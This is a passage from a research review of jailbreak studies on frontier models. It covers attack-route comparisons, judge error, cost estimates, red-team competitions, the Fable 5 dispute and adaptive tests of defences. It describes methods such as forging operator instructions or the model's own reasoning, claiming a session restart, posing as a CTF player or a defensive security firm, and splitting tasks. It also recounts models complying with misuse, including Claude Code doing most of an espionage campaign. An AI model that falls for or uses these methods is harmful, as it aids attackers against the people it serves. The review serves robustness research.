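1 − (1 − q)^K.

With q at 50%, the chance that at least one of three flagged responses is correctly flagged is 87.5%. This again assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that misunderstands a request may make the same mistake on all three responses, and the corrected success rate would then still be too high. The estimate also relies on one annotator's labels.

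Training the attacker makes a judge's errors matter more, because an attacker rewarded for high scores can learn to produce responses that merely fool the judge. Limbach and colleagues found that their trained attacker kept a clear lead over the untrained version after the correction, so not all of its gains came from fooling the judge. A real attacker who lacks the expertise to answer a dangerous question may also be unable to tell which of several hundred flagged answers is correct.

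## Comparisons of attack routes on the same models

Most jailbreak experiments test one attack route at a time, each with its own models, requests and judge. Comparing routes requires keeping all three the same and changing only the attack. Two 2026 studies come close to this on large commercial models.

### Four attack families on three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The test covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cyberattacks and child safety.

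Two of the four attack families were the automated searches TAP and PAIR. The third was one-shot persuasion, in which an attacker model rewrote each request once, for instance to add an appeal to authority, and received no reply. The fourth applied six fixed kinds of obfuscation, such as encoding the text.

An automated scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five models from five companies then rated each flagged response, and Franco counted a response as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful. The percentages below are shares of attempts. For TAP and PAIR, one attempt is a whole search on one request.

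| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR), partial runs | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The last row makes the models look slightly safer than they are because each request had six obfuscated versions. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 could have covered up to 1.0% of the requests, which is still very low. Encoded requests worked on GPT-4 in 2023, so developers seem to have largely closed that gap in safety training, at least in these two models.

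Much of the tree search's advantage over fixed obfuscation may come from rewriting each request in fresh, natural language, and only part of it from adapting to the model's replies. Persuasion, a static attack, did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. Against both Fable models, just over half of the tree search's successes came at its first step, before there were any replies to adapt to. The data therefore support a narrower claim than Franco's conclusion that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones.

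The overall rates also depend on the mix of requests. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). Opus 4.8 would therefore rank last on a benchmark of cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5.1 on one about manipulation.

### Missing replies, a new attacker and unfinished runs

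The three models differed far more in their vulnerability to persuasion than to tree search, and this finding is more robust than most of the other differences. However, the models often returned empty replies, which complicates the comparison because an empty reply can never count as a jailbreak.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a reply, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
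| Tree search, success among attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, success among attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappears once the empty replies are left out. Its advantage under persuasion does not.

Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but some may have come from external safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues found that Anthropic's interface blocked all of their unaltered requests to Fable 5 before the model generated any text. If some of Franco's empty replies were also blocked this way, the rates among answered attempts better measure the models' trained refusals. They are still an imperfect measure because each model answered a different set of prompts. If a filter stops the most dangerous requests, the model has less reason to refuse the ones that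 remain.

Franco also used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which was tested some months after the other two models, so part of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could be due to better attacks. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped all the attack families about equally, whereas the decline was much larger under persuasion. This isn't very convincing, because one-shot persuasion depends on the quality of a single prompt, while a search can make up for a weak attacker by trying again. A better counterargument is that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5 (5.5% versus 10.2%), which a stronger attacker would not explain.

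Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so comparing them avoids the problem of differing attackers. Persuasion succeeded about seven times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, while tree search succeeded 1.7 times as often. The finding that models differ more in their resistance to persuasion than to tree search therefore doesn't depend on Fable 5.1, but the size of the decline between the two Fable models does.

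The PAIR results are the least complete. A software fault stopped the run against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, the run against Opus 4.8 covered 38, and Franco abandoned the run against Fable 5.1 because of its cost. Franco calls the 4.7% for Fable 5 a lower bound, which is true of the number of jailbreaks but not necessarily of the rate, since the untested subcategories could raise or lower it. In the first three categories, where both attacks seem to have covered the same requests, PAIR produced 156 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 and tree search produced 117. But PAIR had a larger budget per request, so it is unclear which method is stronger.

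### How many successes the judges rejected

The panel confirmed 3,217 (47%) of the 6,840 responses that the scorers had flagged, but the share varied greatly between attacks. For PAIR against Opus 4.8, it was only 15.5%, which implies that the scorer had flagged about 49% of the attempts. For tree search against the same model, the scorer had flagged about 16%. PAIR would therefore have looked three times as effective as tree search by the scorer's verdicts, but it was slightly less effective by the panel's. PAIR's larger budget is a likely reason, since each extra try is another chance of a false positive.

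In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored the responses itself, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of those the model flagged. The model may have been a more accurate scorer, or a stricter one that missed more real successes. The panel saw only flagged responses, so it could not correct for successes that a scorer missed.

The five judges also disagreed with one another. GPT-6 Astra Pro considered 66.5% of the flagged responses harmful, and three of the other judges between 58% and 66%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. More than half of the confirmed jailbreaks must therefore have needed the votes of all four judges other than Gemini. The number of votes required has a large effect on the combined rates for tree search and persuasion:

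| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold. Opus 4.8 was the least robust if one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was if the rule required three or more. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. Franco read some of the unanimous ones and found that about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal or an educational framing, which would have misled a judge who read only the opening, but then supplied the harmful content.

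Gao compared judges with human labels, which makes it possible to say which ones were mistaken. On 596 responses, a purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones (its recall), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general-purpose models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. A judge reports, on average, a success rate of

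true rate × recall / precision.

If half of the responses in a set like this one were harmful, the measured success rate would be 58% with the classifier and less than 4% with the lowest-recall judge.

The grading method matters as well as the grading model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators on the same human-labelled responses, using the same underlying model for every evaluator that needed one. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, did best overall.

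### Fixed combinations on four companies' models

Timm and colleagues compared four companies' models under the same static attacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and made 1,500 combinations of them. A program generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

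Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
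|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The expert used the same techniques, but mainly included the effective ones more often and left out those that added nothing. Across models and domains, success rates with and without expert guidance had a correlation of 0.93. The expert therefore seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, but found no universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models.

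This does not conflict with Franco's results, although Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 in an earlier round. A universal jailbreak has to work on most of a domain without being rewritten, whereas tree search writes a new prompt for each request. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of a much broader set of requests.

This test left out dynamic attacks because each one needs a separate search against a live target. Timm and colleagues write that such searches are practical for a few prompts but not for so many combinations and requests. Franco's experience with PAIR suggests that the obstacle is real.

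### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

For Grok and Gemini, the headline cost is simply the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A second estimate models an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal one:

cost = price per try × tries per combination × combinations per success × redundancy.

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. The attacker then tries the remaining combinations 95 more times to confirm that they work on at least 75% of requests. The redundancy factor raises the effort required if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ideas to find.

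Suppose that a try costs $0.02, 10% of combinations survive the first test, one in 50 turns out to be universal, and the redundancy factor is 1.5. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries per combination on average, so the estimate is

$0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $26.

With no successes, the formula would divide by zero. However, finding no universal combinations in 1,000 random ones implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal. Timm and colleagues therefore used three successes instead of zero, which gives $14,200. The same figure applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also failed, so it can't be used to rank the models that share it. It also applies only to this kind of random search, and an adaptive attack could cost less.

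The two estimates rank the models in the same order but the domains in different orders. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok in cyber, its weakest domain, apparently calculated by simple division. The second estimate for cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains in which random search succeeded against Grok. The announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

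Judge errors probably make the counts too low. On 600 responses labelled by people, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates applied to every combination, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about

0.764 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1 ≈ 69%

and fall short of the threshold. It would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach 75%. All of the real jailbreaks in the labelled sample came from Gemini and Grok models, so the miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown.

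External safeguards account for some of the differences between models and domains. Without any jailbreak, the providers' interfaces blocked at least 80% of biological requests to every model, which may be why biology was the most resistant domain. In chemistry, OpenAI's interface blocked no more than 3% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model never complied, probably mainly because of its own refusal layer.

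A test of the whole product can miss weaknesses in the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. Every variant with the production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

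### What a successful jailbreak yields

A model can comply with a request and still answer it badly, for example because the jailbreak makes the question hard to read. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss in five of Anthropic's own models. They put harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, into 28 jailbreaks and compared the models' accuracy with and without them. The relative loss is

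(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy,

so a fall from 60% to 40% is a loss of 20 percentage points, or 33% of the original accuracy.

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, or 20.4 points. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which the stronger models could decode and Haiku could not. On the other jailbreaks, the stronger models lost less than 10% on average. A collection with fewer ciphers would therefore have given smaller average losses.

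The loss also depended on the task, averaging 12.0% across the models on a test that mainly requires recall and 21.8% on the test that requires the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40%. If further experiments confirm this result, success rates for chat could overstate how much an attacker gains from a jailbroken agent.

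The usefulness of answers obtained by automated search is harder to judge. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found losses from near zero for many-shot attacks to over 90% for attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP. Rewriting can change the question, so the model may answer something easier or less useful. But that work used older models, and none of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study needs another model to write it, so the value of the answers from Franco's tree searches is unknown. Harmless multiple-choice questions are also only a rough proxy for dangerous projects, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

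Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### Which routes the comparisons leave out

The largest gaps in these comparisons are long-context attacks and attacks through tools. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) is a partial exception, because it runs long-context attacks and PAIR against the same commercial models, though its main purpose is to promote a new attack that beats both. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tests eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests. For two of those models it allows only 2,048 tokens of context, too few for an attack with hundreds of examples. With 50 requests, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

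| Study | Routes compared | Main routes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Franco | Fixed obfuscation, one-shot persuasion, automated search | Gradual conversations, long contexts, tools |
| Timm and colleagues | Static combinations, including invented history and scripted follow-ups | Adaptive search, long contexts, agents with tools |
| *For Research Purpose Only* | Automated search, long contexts | Tools |
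| Limbach and colleagues | Several kinds of automated search | Gradual conversations, long contexts, tools |
| Zhang and colleagues, *MT-JailBench* | Five conversational attacks | Single prompts, long contexts, tools |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | The same requests with and without tools | Gradual conversations, long contexts |

Comparing success rates from separate papers is a poor way to fill the gaps, because the papers differ in more than the type of attack. Limbach and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded on 90% of requests to Qwen2.5-32B, and Franco's tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8. But the trained attacker had 512 responses per request to work with and a much weaker target, and it was tested on 40 requests instead of 7,826 and scored by a different judge. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between the two rates, so they are no evidence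 that trained attackers are better than tree search.

Even current leaderboards may not show which attack route works better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking per attempt on chemical weapons requests and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. These rates are useful for comparing the models but not the attack routes, because each rate combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

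Even when attacks are tested on the same models and requests, the comparison is imperfect because their budgets can differ. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists a budget of 80 for TAP and 5 for an attack with ready-made suffixes in its controlled comparison. Giving every attack the same number of queries would not necessarily be fairer, since one long-context query can use as much compute as hundreds of short ones.

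Using the same judge for every route can also bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks which add meaningless strings may lead a model to give confused, invented answers, which common judges sometimes count as harmful. This would overstate the success of those attacks compared with persuasion. They recommend checking a judge's error rates separately for each target and each kind of attack. For tools, testers would also have to decide what counts as an equal success, because a harmful tool call that fails is a different outcome from a full set of written instructions.

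## Expert red-teaming and the record of deployed systems

Expert red-teamers attack a product by whatever route works, so their results don't show reliably how the routes compare. But their tests are realistic, because they attack the product that people use, with its external safeguards on, and can invent new methods when the known ones fail. A skilled team often succeeds eventually, so how much effort a break takes can be more informative than whether it happens.

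### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems answered prohibited requests almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

The institute's best-known result compares tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

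The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from 18 December 2025, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That description goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the institute did not name the two systems or state that they came from the same developer. It found large differences between developers elsewhere, so some of the gap could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time.

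There is also only one time for each system, and luck plays a large part in how long a search takes. Suppose that an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute of work. With observed times of 10 and 420 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the true average times would run from

42 / 39 ≈ 1.1 to 42 × 39 ≈ 1,600.

Judging by the times alone, the second system might be barely harder to break than the first. The better evidence of improvement is that the expert had to develop a new attack for the second system, while a public one had worked on the first.

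The institute links the progress to extra layers of protection, including safety training such as deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It did not measure how much each layer contributed, so the seven hours do not measure the strength of the refusal layer alone.

Progress was also uneven. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. For the same model, a universal jailbreak took much longer to find for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. The institute says this is likely because developers build some monitoring systems for a single category of harm, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without over-refusal. Even within a category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

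Access to the weights made attacks very fast, but attacks on the less well-defended closed models were about as fast. Keeping the weights private therefore does not protect a model much if the developer invests little in safeguards.

### Later tests of the leading models

Expert hours may already be a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When an attack is automated, its difficulty depends more on compute and on how long the provider tolerates the attempts.

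Testers spent far longer than seven hours on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release in June, and none had found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI did not find one with its static attacks either, and from those attacks it put the cost of a random search above $14,200. The thousands of hours cover many people and several kinds of test, so they are not directly comparable with one expert's time on one category.

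OpenAI reports a large improvement in trained refusals on its own cyber jailbreak tests, from 59% of requests refused by GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% by GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that Astra is more robust over longer interactions, and says it checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Those checks are sensible, but a model can improve a great deal on familiar attacks without improving as much on new ones.

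Refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio had seen earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, refuse requests about evading biological screening even with the external classifiers off, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated configurations on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

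### A public competition with 1.8 million attempts

Institute staff and company testers are few, and they may share habits. A public competition brings in more people with more varied ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited anyone to attack AI agents between 8 March and 6 April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors.

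Participants attacked 22 models, each given a false name, in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Each job had rules, simulated tools and a specific violation that participants tried to cause. New jobs appeared every week, and the $171,800 in prizes depended on how many attacks succeeded and how quickly. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, and human experts handled appeals.

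Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports a higher overall attack success rate, 12.7%, because it counts successes per user session, and one session can contain several attempts.

The paper calls all of these attacks prompt injections, but only the indirect ones rely on planted instructions, for example in a log file. In the direct ones, the participant plays the agent's user and asks for something the agent should not do.

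| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a prohibited goal | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Only the direct attacks bear on refusal, and only in part. The medical clerk's rule against discussing other patients and a sales agent's price limit for insulin were in the system prompt, and breaking such a rule resembles the failures in *Governance Decay* more than it does a jailbreak. Direct requests for prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, come closest to what refusal training covers, and only 4.8% of those sessions succeeded. The much higher indirect rates mainly reflect whether a model can tell data from instructions. The direct and indirect rates also come from different jobs, so the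 gap between them does not isolate the effect of planting an instruction.

In several of the most common strategies, participants wrote text that appeared to come from a more trusted source, such as new instructions from the operator, the model's own reasoning, or a notice that the session had restarted. These attacks are possible because the model receives the operator's text, the user's text and its own as one stream of tokens, and has to infer who wrote each part.

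### How far attacks carried over

Gray Swan and the institute then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. One attack per job produced violations in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model. With ten attacks per job, most models broke the rules in nearly every job, including two that had not taken part in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded, and because in the ten-attack test a single success counts as a violation for the whole job.

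Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Limbach and colleagues found that their trained attackers instead became less effective when moved from strong targets to weak ones. The studies measured different things, because a competition attack is a fixed text, while a trained attacker writes a new prompt each time. A person who has to beat a strong model may also find a more general trick than a program trained against one target.

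Some attacks needed little adjustment between jobs. One single-message attack caused violations in 58% of the jobs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. The UK AI Security Institute compared success rates for attacks from the competition with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation was about 0.31. If the comparison covered all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the result does not rule out a fairly strong relationship.

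Comparisons between individual models also support this. O3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates, and the much larger GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly more robust than GPT-4o. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences. That is plausible, but the R² covers both attacks on refusals and planted instructions, and may not hold for either separately.

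Public contests have since moved further from testing refusal. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes the company's October 2026 competition, which offers $300,000 in prizes and is entirely about planted instructions. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, the easiest models broke within minutes, and even those from OpenAI and Anthropic usually broke within about a day. Developers have made their models much more robust since then, and Fredrikson says that fewer people now have both the skill and the will to attack them. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but if his account is right, a lack of new public jailbreaks could partly mean that fewer people are looking for them.

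### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. A dispute followed over whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed and how much any failure mattered.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with prompts shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

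The more consequential claim came from researchers at Amazon, who reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

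Anthropic wrote in its statement that day that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It called this a narrow jailbreak and argued that recalling models over such jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

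The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon report more fully. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

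If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that was not already available, but the safeguards may still have failed. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, which included developing exploits but not finding vulnerabilities that other models can find. By that standard, most of the behaviour in the Amazon report was close to acceptable, but the classifiers seem to have missed the demonstration when they should have caught it.

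Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, but this does not establish how serious officials thought the jailbreak was. The order is weak evidence of severity because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment.

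Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Because the company changed an external safeguard rather than the model's trained refusals, the episode is better evidence about filters than about refusals. Both face the same underlying difficulty, since a defender and an attacker can use exactly the same words to ask a model to find and fix flaws.

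### A scale for severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of scores for four properties:

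- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

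Anthropic illustrates the first property with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the scale measures the consequences of a broken refusal rather than how easily the refusal breaks.

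This is a reasonable basis for deciding how urgently to respond, and a better one than a count of successful attacks. But as freely available models improve, the same failure in a leading model will get a lower score, even if attackers can do more harm in total. This scoring also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute, since a jailbreak whose results weaker models can match would score low or zero for capability gain.

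Automated search makes the third property harder to assess. In its June post, Anthropic gave a low score to jailbreaks that take skilled prompting and many retries. But a program can make those retries, so an attack that would be laborious by hand may take little human effort.

### What attackers do outside tests

Developers' threat reports are the main public evidence on real misuse, and the methods they describe are mostly simple. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how government-backed hackers used Gemini. Those who tried to get past its safety controls used basic measures or publicly available jailbreak prompts, and failed.

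A later Google report, from November 2025, describes a more successful attempt. After Gemini refused to help a hacker linked to China, the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. Gemini then gave useful information, and the hacker later used the same excuse for other requests. Changing the stated purpose after a refusal is a simple form of adaptive attack.

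The most serious case Anthropic described in 2025 combined several routes. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

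Splitting the task resembles the conversational attacks in the experiments, and STAR also relied partly on a professional role. Using an agent fits the finding that models refuse less when they have tools, but nobody reran the campaign without tools, so the case cannot confirm it. None of the three accounts describes an attack that used hundreds of examples in a long context or a large automated search for a wording.

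That absence is weak evidence that real attackers avoid those routes. An attacker could run a search on an open model and send only the finished prompt to Claude or Gemini, where it would look like a single attempt. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model never appears in a provider's records. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they withhold details that would help others repeat the attack.

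The reports do not count failed attempts either, so we cannot tell from the number of cases which route works best. Suppose 1,000 attackers pretend to be security professionals and 1% succeed, while 10 attackers run automated searches and half succeed. A complete list of successes would contain ten cases of pretence and five of search, even though search was 50 times as likely to work.

Some misuse does not require a jailbreak. In mid-2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety. If each exchange looked like ordinary use, the model would have had no reason to refuse it.

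## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

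Tests of defences can also help explain why refusals break. If training a model to refuse partway through a reply stopped prefilling attacks but not gradual conversational ones, shallow alignment would be a good explanation only for the prefilling attacks.

### Twelve defences

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, so their failure is better evidence about how researchers test defences than about trained refusals.

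| Kind of defence | What it assumes | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Better instructions keep the model on track | RPO 98%, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Resistance carries over to new attacks | Circuit breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters | A classifier can recognise an attack from its text | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
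| Hidden checks | The attacker cannot anticipate the check | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

Fixed test sets misled the developers partly because the attacks in them were old. A standard injection template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, while an automated search succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly against the template on that model. Some developers had also trained their defences on known attacks, and those who ran automated searches usually ran generic ones with small budgets.

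Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more resources. Against the two jailbreak defences, they trained an attacker model, gave it the method section of the defence's paper, and allowed it 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. For prompt injections, they used an evolutionary search that could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

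These conditions are demanding for a defence, partly because the scores that guided the trained attacker included the probability of a harmful answer, which most chat services do not reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Their 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers is therefore compatible with the 54% that an automated Crescendo achieved. Both are far above the 3.8% average in the developers' own tests.

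### Training refusal deeper into the reply

The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues nearly stopped prefilling and halved the success of an automated search. They also helped against an attack that only changes the sampling settings, reducing its success rate from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. Unusual settings sometimes produce an opening that isn't a refusal, so a model that can recover from a bad start should resist them better.

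*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar split. Its method trains a model on its own replies, with feedback on every token. The gains were clearest against attacks on the first few tokens. Against an attacker model that repeatedly revises prompts using a judge's scores, two small models improved, but three others, including Qwen3-8B, got worse.

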